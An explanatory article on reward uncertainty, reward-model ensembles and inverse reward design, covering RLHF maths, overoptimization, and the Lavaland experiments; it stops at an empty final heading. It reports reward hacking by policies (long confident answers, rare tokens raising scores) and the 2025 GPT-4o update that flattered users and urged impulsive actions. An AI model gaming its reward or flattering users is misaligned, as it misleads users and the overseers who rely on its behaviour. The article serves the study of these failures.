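# Reward uncertainty and reward-model ensembles, from inverse reward design to language models

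## Reward functions, reward models and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. People either write a formula for the reward or fit a model to examples of what they like, and either way the reward can leave out something they care about. Reward uncertainty is the idea that a system should treat the reward as evidence, possibly incomplete or wrong, of what people want, instead of as the goal itself. The idea took a clear form in 2017 in work on simulated agents. Researchers now apply it mostly to large language models, where the usual tool is an ensemble. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same job, and how much they disagree indicates how far to trust them.

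### Rewards, policies and proxies

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps the reading to an action. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, off otherwise".

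The reward in this example depends only on the temperature. A policy that clicks the heater on and off every few seconds and wears out the boiler earns as much as a quiet one, provided the room stays between 68 and 72. The people who live in the house would rate the two policies differently. Their rating, if anyone could write it down in full, is the true reward. The temperature formula is a proxy reward, which the system trains on in place of the true one.

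The thermostat's reward function is easy to repair by adding a penalty for each click of the switch. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a system that answers questions in ordinary language. True human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), and qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Developers therefore learn a proxy from human judgements, but a learned proxy can also leave things out.

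In a well-known case from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said this signal was often useful but conceded that the update's changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply at that moment, but gives little information about whether the reply helped them later. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

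### Learning a score from pairs of responses

The standard way to build a learned proxy and train a language model with it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they adjust the language model, which is now the policy, so that its responses score higher. The set-up is shorter than the thermostat's, with one prompt, one response and one score for the whole response. By 2026, RLHF was one of several stages in training a commercial model, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

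The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. The training data are comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one. To get from picks to scores, researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength is $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, the chance that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

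$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any real number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0.

For example, a reward model might score two responses to a prompt about removing a wine stain from a wool rug, giving 1.5 to one that recommends cold water and 0.3 to one that recommends bleach. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks the cold-water response is $\sigma(1.2)$, or about 0.77. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's actual choice. If the labeller picked cold water, the loss is $-\ln 0.77$, about 0.26, and the training step widens the gap between the scores a little.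 If the labeller picked bleach, the loss is 1.46 and the step narrows the gap, with a gradient more than three times as large. A training set contains tens or hundreds of thousands of such pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would fit the labeller's choice exactly as well as 1.5 and 0.3. This does no harm with a single reward model, but with several, two models could agree on every comparison and still differ by a hundred points on every response. A naive measure of their disagreement would then be very large. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair towards being centred on zero. The rug responses would settle near 0.6 and −0.6, whatever constant had initially been added to both.

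### Two ways to use the score

The simpler use, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Every answer therefore requires n generations.

The other use is the last step of RLHF, which changes the policy. Left to chase the score alone, the training can pull a language model a long way from anything its developers started with, into repeated text or sudden switches of language. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi$ for the policy in training, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\rho$ for the distribution of prompts. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

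$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much more probable the policy makes its own responses than the starting model did, averaged over those responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the score must rise to offset each unit of divergence. Suppose the starting model would give some response one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it one time in ten. The logarithm of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.46 points of reward each time the response appears, and the shift is worthwhile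 only if the response scores well above its alternatives. The penalty is heavy when the policy favours responses that the starting model almost never produced, but light when it only drops responses that the starting model used to give.

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 include this penalty. Best-of-n has a similar built-in limit, since its KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for n = 16.

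The KL penalty does not depend on where the reward model is wrong. It penalizes a move towards a response that the reward model rates correctly as much as an equal move towards one that it badly overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point and add that the policy should move where there is good reason to be confident of an improvement.

### When the score stops tracking what people want

Both procedures search for high scores, and a high score can come from a good response or from a mistake in the reward model. A harder search finds more of these mistakes. In overoptimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Experimenters usually measure this by using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding answers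 that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare tokens (word fragments) that happen to raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model's training.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy may get a very high proxy reward on new prompts, but the proxy is an inaccurate measure of the intended goal.

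*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding a policy that maximizes the proxy while lowering the true reward. It cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that no proxy is safe from this unless one of the two reward functions is constant. This is slightly too strong, since a proxy identical to the true reward is also safe, but nobody has such a proxy. The practical questions are which of the proxy's errors the search for a policy will reach, and whether anything can flag them beforehand.

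The reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but optimization keeps changing the policy, so the reward model has to score responses less and less like the ones it learned from. This distribution shift is a reason to expect errors late in training.

### Ignorance and noise

Flagging a reward model's likely errors requires some measure of its uncertainty, which can be of two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that one could in principle find out, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that no further information would remove. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates both with a die. How many sides it has is an epistemic question, and which face a fair six-sided die will show on the next throw is an aleatoric one. Counting the sides settles the first question, but the chance of each face stays at one in six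 however long one studies the die.

Preference data contain both kinds of uncertainty. A hundred people asked which of two short poems about a goldfish is better may split evenly. Asking another hundred would give a more precise estimate of the split, but the next person's choice would remain a toss-up. If a prompt instead asks for advice on a rare plant disease and the training data contain nothing similar, the reward model still returns a number, as it does for any input. Here the problem is missing data, which a few hundred labelled comparisons from botanists could fix.

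A single reward model cannot distinguish disagreement among people from a lack of relevant training data. If it gives two responses the same score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a one-half probability of being preferred, whether people are evenly divided or nothing in the training data is relevant to the comparison.

### Why several networks make a gauge

An ensemble offers a way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. The method, as *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes it for neural networks in general, is to train each member on the same data from a different random starting point and with the examples in a different order. The members end up different because a large network has many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on where it began. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*,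 explain that such ensembles work because different random starts lead to quite different solutions, while variations around one trained network stay close to it in their predictions.

All these solutions fit the training data, so they roughly agree on familiar inputs, but nothing in training makes them agree elsewhere. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) explains this in terms of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Networks that are all in low-loss regions for the training data may be in very different places on the loss surface for other kinds of data. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification in reward models, meaning that the preference data do not determine what the score should be on unfamiliar inputs.

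Suppose, for example, that the preferred response in the comparisons is nearly always both longer and more accurate. One network may learn to score mainly on length and another mainly on accuracy, and both would fit the labels equally well. Their scores match on responses like those in the data. If the policy then begins to produce long, inaccurate answers as it is trained to score higher, the two scores will differ on those answers, where a warning is useful.

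*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, takes the mean of the members' scores as the reward estimate and their standard deviation as its uncertainty. Suppose three reward models score response A at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and response B at 0.2, 1.3 and 4.5. Both means are 2.0, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for A and about 2.2 for B. A single model that gave the average scores would rate the two responses equally.

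The same framework splits the uncertainty about a labeller's choice into its two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 if the labeller picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p_\theta$ be the probability that member $\theta$ assigns to a pick of the first. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[p_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the variance of the members' predictions, which measures epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average coin-flip variance that the members predict, which measures aleatoric uncertainty. If two members both predict 0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25, because both predict that people are divided. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of that total is now epistemic. The goldfish poems should look like the first case, and the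 plant disease will hopefully look like the second.

This accounting assumes, as the Bradley-Terry model does, that each response has one fixed but unknown true score and that all the noise is in the labeller's choice. Some researchers drop this assumption and have the reward model output a normal distribution for each response instead of a single number. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains that the width of this distribution reflects ambiguity in the human data, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The spread of an ensemble's scores measures epistemic uncertainty instead. A more principled way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to compute a posterior, which gives the probability of each possible reward function given the evidence. The full calculation is infeasible for a large network, and an ensemble of a few separately trained models is a crude substitute.

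Disagreement is a crude gauge because it misses errors that all the members make. If every network in the made-up case had learned to reward length, all of them would give the long, inaccurate answer a high score, the spread would be close to zero, and the gauge would wrongly indicate that the answer was safe.

### Asking and holding back

Developers can use a usable measure of uncertainty in two opposing ways. The first is active learning, in which they send the responses that the ensemble members disagree on to human labellers and train again on the answers. Labels are expensive, and labelling a response that every member already scores alike teaches the models little. Some methods also give the policy a bonus for trying uncertain responses, so that there are informative ones to label. Active learning makes sense only for epistemic uncertainty, so money spent on relabelling the goldfish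 poems is mostly wasted.

The other use is caution, or pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate of the reward where it is uncertain. Training can subtract a penalty from the scores of uncertain responses or leave those responses out. In the example above, a cautious best-of-n would return A, because its lowest score is 1.8 against B's 0.2. Taking the lowest score is one of several rules for combining the members' scores. Caution needs no labeller, and it can be applied at every training step or to every user prompt. But it can also rule out good responses. B may be a better answer than anything in the training data, in which case the member that gave it 4.5 was right, but a policy trained to avoid disagreement between members will still learn to avoid B. Asking for a label would have settled whether the high score was right.

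## Inverse reward design (2017): a written reward as evidence of what is wanted

A reward written by hand is a single formula, so it has no ensemble members whose disagreement could serve as a warning. A robot that follows it cannot easily infer which parts the designer thought hard about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a way to estimate this. It treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants and interprets it in light of the environments in which the designer tested it.

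*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then reaches lava, a terrain she never considered. Her formula still returns a number for lava, but she never intended that value, and a robot that takes it at face value may drive straight in. More recent written rewards, such as the test programs that score a language model's code, can have similar gaps.

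### The design problem and its inverse

The method needs a description of how Alice writes a reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term world model for the robot's world without any reward, which consists of its states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and a limit on the number of steps. $\tilde M$ is the world model in which Alice tests the robot. A trajectory $\xi$ is one run through a world model. A vector of features $\phi(\xi)$ records what matters about the run, such as the number of steps, grass cells and lava cells, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice wants the robot to maximize the sum with the true weights $w^*$, but she cannot write those down reliably, so she supplies proxy weights $\tilde w$.

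Singh, Lewis and Barto had formulated her task in 2010 as the reward design problem. The designer has a set of possible proxies and a prediction of how the robot will behave under each, and she picks one that will make the robot's behaviour in $\tilde M$ score well under the true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot is given the proxy she chose, the world model, the set of proxies she could have chosen and the prediction of its own behaviour, and it has to infer the true reward. Inverse reward design thus infers a reward from a formula that someone wrote, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers one from watching someone act.

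One assumption makes the inference possible: a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. The assumption is silent about every other environment. Formally,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big), \qquad \tilde\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big].$$

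Here $\pi$ is the predicted behaviour of the robot under the proxy, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector that this behaviour produces. The number $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at her job. At zero she picks proxies at random, and at very high values she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

$$P(w^*=w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi(v)\big)\,dv.$$

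$P(w)$ is the prior, the probability of each candidate reward before the robot sees the proxy. In the normalizing constant $\tilde Z(w)$, $v$ runs over all the proxies Alice could have written, and $\tilde\phi(v)$ is the average feature vector that $v$ would have produced.

A small example shows why this constant matters. Suppose Alice's test park has two routes to the target, one of four steps with three on grass, and one of six steps on dirt. Each step has a reward of −1, and the true weight on grass is either 0 or −2, with equal prior probability. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt route, which is worth −6 under both weights, so the numerator is the same for both. The constant differs because it also depends on the value of the grass route. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the robot always takes the best route under its proxy, and half the available proxies lead to each route. If the weight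 on grass is 0, the grass route is worth −4, and the probability that Alice would pick a proxy leading to the dirt route is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4})$, or about 0.12. If the weight is −2, the grass route is worth −10 and the probability is about 0.98. The probability that the weight is −2 therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.89.

### Two approximations

The park had only two behaviours to compare. In general, the constant covers every proxy Alice might have written, and there are infinitely many if the weights can take any value. Computing it requires solving a planning problem for each proxy to find out what the robot would do. The constant also depends on the candidate $w$, so it does not cancel when an algorithm compares two candidates. Statisticians call a likelihood of this kind doubly intractable.

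One way round this is to sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a finite set of weights, plan with each, record the resulting features $\phi_i$, and replace the integral by a sum. They found that it helped to include the candidate $w$ itself, with the features $\phi_w$ that the robot would collect by optimizing it:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\big(w^\top\phi_w\big) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i\big).$$

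(The published formula has no $\beta$ in its first term, apparently a slip.)

Their other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}.$$

With this constant, the posterior is the same as in a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans in the training environment with Alice's proxy, notes the features of the resulting behaviour, and infers a reward as if it had watched $\beta$ expert demonstrations with those features. Greater confidence in Alice's skill corresponds to a larger $\beta$, and so to more imaginary demonstrations. Replacing the proxy's formula with the behaviour it produces loses little, because the model already assumes that the proxy carries information only about good behaviour in training.

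### Why the lava weight stays where it started

Now suppose the training environment contains no lava. Split the candidate weights into the lava weight $\ell$ and all the others, $u$. Every trajectory in the training environment has a lava count of zero, whichever proxy produced it, so $\ell$ drops out of the numerator and out of the normalizing constant. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the rest,

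$$P(u,\ell \mid \tilde w,\tilde M) \propto \left[\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, u^\top\tilde\phi_u\big)}{\tilde Z(u)}\,P(u)\right] P(\ell),$$

and the posterior for $\ell$ is simply its prior. Whatever number Alice's proxy happens to contain for lava, 0 or +5 or −40, has no effect on it. In an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell gave the intuition. Changing the score for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour in development, so there is no reason to expect that the designer gave that score much thought.

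The robot ends up fairly confident about grass and completely uncertain about lava. If it started with a prior that linked the two, for instance that designers who dislike one rough terrain tend to dislike others, learning about grass would shift its estimate for lava a little.

### To cross or to go round

Given a posterior, the robot must still choose a route. Suppose a four-step route crosses one lava cell and a six-step route avoids it. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the lava weight is −10, 0 or +7 with equal probability.

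| Lava weight | Cross | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +7 | +3 | −6 |
| Average | −5 | −6 |
| Worst case | −14 | −6 |

A planner that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava, because crossing has an expected reward of −5 and going round gives −6. A robot certain that the lava weight is −1, the average of the three candidates, would do the same, so the planner's uncertainty about the weight has no effect on its choice. A worst-case planner goes round, because crossing would give −14 if the weight were −10. Going round earns 8 more than crossing if the true weight is −10, but 9 less if it is +7, as it would be if the red stuff were a magic carpet that made the trip more pleasant.

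Standard decision theory recommends maximizing expected value, and Filan pressed Hadfield-Menell on this point. Hadfield-Menell answered that planning on the average usually leads to nearly the same behaviour as taking the proxy literally, because it values every state the designer overlooked at its prior average. He also thought that a better prior would give more weight to severe failures than the Berkeley group's Gaussian, which is symmetric and so makes a windfall as likely as an equally large disaster. He saw planning for bad cases as a way to build in this knowledge without specifying it exactly. Filan pointed out that heavier tails would not help if they were equally heavy on both sides, and Hadfield-Menell agreed.

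The example supports both views. If the chance of −10 rises to one half and the other two weights share the rest, crossing is worth −7.25 on average, and the expected-value planner also goes around. Someone who could write down an accurate prior over unforeseen things would not need the worst-case rule. Nobody can do that for a robot in the open world, so the dispute is over whether pessimism is a good enough substitute.

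### The worst case of a route and the worst case of a step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weight vectors $w_i$ from the posterior and plan against the worst of them, in one of two ways:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\,\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_i\, w_i^\top\phi(s_t).$$

The expression on the left uses one vector for the whole trajectory, while on the right the planner picks the worst vector separately at every state $s_t$. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of tar, and the posterior sample contains two vectors. The first gives lava −10 and tar +5, and the second gives lava +4 and tar −8. Ignoring step costs, the route totals −5 under the first vector and −4 under the second, so its worst case as a whole is −5. Picking the worst vector at each state instead gives −10 for the lava and −8 for the tar, a total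 of −18, which is lower than the route's total under either vector.

The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, and it was substantially more reliable in a preliminary comparison. The group suspected this was because the sample was small. With few vectors, there may be none that gives every unfamiliar terrain a low reward, and the route-wide minimum then misses a danger. For each terrain, the step-by-step minimum needs only one vector that gives that terrain a low reward.

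### Caution needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at cautious planning "totally failed", as he told Filan, and it took him a long time to find out why. The cause was the zero point of the reward. Shifting every feature vector by a constant $\phi_0$ adds $w_i^\top\phi_0$ to all the scores under $w_i$. This doesn't affect an expected-value planner, because every option gains the same average amount. But a worst-case planner compares scores across weight vectors, so adding a different constant for each vector can change its choice. The training evidence cannot determine these constants, since the posterior is the same whatever the shift. Learned reward models have a similar ambiguity in their zero point.

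In the lava example, the robot's choice depends on which route is the zero point. If the planner measures both routes relative to the detour, the detour scores 0 under all three weight vectors and crossing scores −8, +2 and +9. The worst cases are 0 and −8, so the cautious robot takes the detour. If the planner measures both relative to crossing, crossing scores 0 throughout and the detour scores +8, −2 and −9. The detour's worst case is then −9, so the robot drives into the lava. In general, the planner chooses the option at zero unless the alternative beats it under every sampled weight vector.

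The remedy is to choose a zero point on which all the vectors must agree, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. Giving the starting state zero reward makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Giving the average features from the training environment zero reward makes it fall back on trajectories like the ones Alice approved. The third option subtracts $\log\int\exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$ under each vector, which measures a trajectory against all the others available. The training average worked best, probably because the test worlds were similar enough to the training world that a familiar kind of route usually existed. The researchers expected the best choice to vary from case to case. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the zero point is the fallback behaviour, and that the designer has to supply it because the inference cannot determine what to do where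 it has no evidence.

### The Lavaland experiments

In the experiments, a robot moved up, down, left or right on a grid of target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test grids were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In each of four conditions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that optimized the proxy literally with robots that planned cautiously using inverse reward design and one of the two approximations of the normalizing constant. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched a lava cell.

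Two of the conditions gave the robot convenient features and drew the proxy weights at random. In the side-effects condition, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, but the training grid had no lava. In the reward-hacking condition, it had two sensors with three indicators each (grass, dirt and target), and the sensors always agreed in training. On the test grid, lava registered as grass on the first sensor and as target on the second, so if the proxy happened to reward the second sensor's target indicator, a robot that took the proxy literally would head for the lava. Inverse reward design leaves it uncertain which sensor's indicators the true reward depends on, since weights on either would have produced the same training behaviour, and the cautious planner heads for a cell that both sensors register as the target.

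In the other two conditions, no feature corresponded to lava. Each terrain type produced noisy 50-dimensional readings, and the designer intended rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observations condition, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains and fitted a linear reward to the readings. In the classifier-features condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target and assigned the three rewards to those labels. The classifier had no label for lava, so it labeled lava cells as one of the three familiar terrains.

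The robots with inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in the two simple conditions, and results were about the same in the raw-observations condition. With classifier features, every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier judged each cell separately, so on a grid with several lava cells it had a fair chance of mistaking at least one for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the training behaviour now came from planning on labels, which are a nonlinear function of the readings. The inference had to find linear weights on the readings that would explain this behaviour, and also estimate how uncertain those weights were. Finding the weights is much easier when the proxy is already linear in the readings.

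The experiments measured whether the robot touched lava, and a robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect record. They therefore show that the method avoids unfamiliar terrain, but not how much true reward it gives up by doing so. The group had also chosen its planning method by testing the options on the features of the two simple conditions, which makes success there a little less impressive than success on the raw readings.

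### Limits of the 2017 method

Risk-averse planning avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if it had not seen one in training. They expected that asking the designer further questions would solve this problem.

The prior also limits the method. The rewards are linear in the features, and the inference works only if the prior gives some probability to a good approximation of the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would express "reach the target, avoid lava", and the posterior would spread over wrong answers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gave a simulated designer a true reward with quadratic terms and ran the inference as though the reward were linear. The posterior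 narrowed, which ordinarily suggests that the robot has learned what people want, but the robot did badly in new environments. A narrow posterior therefore means only that the evidence favours one of the rewards the prior allows.

The method is also hard to scale because it solves explicit planning problems during inference. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the available Bayesian inference methods still could not track this kind of uncertainty in a system powerful enough to be a threat. He valued the models mainly as a tool for analysis.

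The model of the designer is also simple. It treats mistakes as independent and random, so its inferences would be wrong if a designer systematically undervalued safety. The 2017 paper involved no human designers, and its closing pages call for studies with people.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment and treated each as an observation of one common true reward. The posterior is then proportional to the product of the prior and the separate likelihoods. Thirty participants recruited online did this for five grid worlds, and others did it for a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments. The resulting rewards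 also had 69.8% less regret (true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments. The participants had to reproduce a trajectory that the experimenters showed them, which is easier than putting one's own wishes into numbers. But the result is evidence that rewards written by real people carry the kind of information the observation model is meant to extract. The robot planned with the average of the posterior, so the studies did not test whether uncertainty about the reward can make a robot more cautious.

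### Asking the designer

Inverse reward design learns from one finished proxy, which shows what the designer considers best in training but little about how she ranks everything else. In a flight-booking example from Mindermann and colleagues, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She tunes her reward until the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight over a $6 flight with a stop. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight in training, so she never adds a penalty for one, and it later books her a cheap overnight flight. Better inference from her proxy would not have helped, because the proxy contains nothing about overnight flights.

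In their method, active inverse reward design, the robot instead shows Alice a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best. In the flight example, it offers two rewards that ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice would choose neither flight for herself, but by picking the second reward she reveals that she minds the overnight leg more than the extra $2. The small set also reduces the computation, since the normalizing constant covers only the rewards on offer.

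To select a question $Q$, the method estimates how much Alice's answer $a$ would reveal about the true reward $r^*$, given the earlier answers $D$:

$$I(a;r^*) = H[a\mid Q,D] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*\sim P(r^*\mid D)}\,H[a\mid Q,r^*],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second subtracts the part of the unpredictability that would remain even if the robot had the true reward, because Alice herself is wavering. What is left is the epistemic part.

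In tests on simulated flight shopping and a small navigation task, questions with few options did worse than full inverse reward design on the first round and better after about five. Well-chosen questions did better than random ones. A variant in which the designer sets one or a few weights while the others stay fixed also worked, and it could recover a quadratic true reward from questions about linear ones if the candidates included quadratic rewards. The simulated designer answered according to the same formula, with the same $\beta$, that the inference assumed, so these results don't test whether that model of the designer is right.

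However, questions about reward functions cannot settle the lava weight if they refer to an environment without lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing new environments as a remedy. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that does so. The robot searches a large set of environments for the one where it would learn most about the true reward from the designer's revised reward, and asks her to make the reward work there. On a simplified driving task, in which a car merges into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and obstacles, the proposed environments tended to be edge cases where the current reward failed, and the car's behaviour in held-out environments improved faster. The robot can only propose environments from the set, so it cannot ask about lava if the simulator has none. He and Dragan warn that a deployment very different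 from the set leaves the robot open to failures nobody anticipated.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to a person with cautious planning. The robot groups the environments it encounters in use into batches, asks a person a question about each environment in the batch, updates its posterior, and carries it over to the next batch. It plans cautiously until the posterior has narrowed. On 12-by-12 grids with simulated answers, this method recovered the true reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on batch size. Active inverse reward design in a single environment came close after about 50 answers but never recovered it exactly. When each new batch contained features missing from earlier batches, the robot needed about 40 answers, so it did learn about its equivalents of lava, but only after encountering them.

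Liampas compared four cautious planners. Two used the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards at each state, and two used the average of the sampled rewards minus their variance multiplied by 1 or 100. A multiplier of 1 gave the best balance between certainty and reward. With a multiplier of 100, or the worst of 100 samples, the robot tended to stay near its starting point, a failing that researchers call blindness to success. Caution greatly reduced the reward while the posterior was wide. This loss vanished at about the time the posterior settled on the right reward, when an incautious planner did equally well.

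These penalties can be strong. In the lava example, the variance of the three possible weights is about 49, so even with a multiplier of 1, crossing scores about −54, and the robot would walk 53 steps to avoid a single cell. Under the worst-case rule, it would walk at most 13. Liampas describes a more troubling possibility, in which the penalty on uncertainty is so heavy that the robot prefers an action it is sure is harmful to a good one whose reward is uncertain.

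## Disagreement among learned models in deep reinforcement learning (2016 to 2022)

Inverse reward design computes a posterior over a handful of weights, which is infeasible for a large neural network. Approximations existed by 2016, but Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) considered them hard to implement and slow to train. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, they instead proposed training an ensemble of five networks separately and averaging their predictions.

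In one test, an ensemble of networks trained on images of handwritten digits was shown letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so a sensible classifier should spread its probability fairly evenly over all ten digits. The ensemble came closer to this as it gained members. The main alternative, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units, stayed confident about some of the letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

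Statisticians usually create variety among models with the bootstrap, which trains each model on its own random resample of the data. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on resamples made their networks worse. Random starting weights and shuffled examples gave enough variety.

Earlier the same year, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) had used an ensemble to help an agent explore. The ensemble consisted of ten output heads on one shared network, each estimating the value of every action, meaning the total future reward to expect after taking it. At the start of each episode, the agent picked one head at random and took the actions with the highest estimates from that head until the episode ended.

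The benefit is clear in a long corridor with a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end. An agent that explores by taking single random steps almost never reaches the far end, and in a corridor of $N$ cells it needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to learn the best route, which is more than half a million for 30 cells. If one of the ten heads overestimates the value of the unexplored end, the agent walks there whenever it draws that head, and then learns whether the estimate was right. On 49 Atari video games, this method reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than the standard algorithm, though its peak scores were similar. As before, resampling the data made little difference, so on Atari every head learned from all of it.

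### Three reward predictors and their video clips

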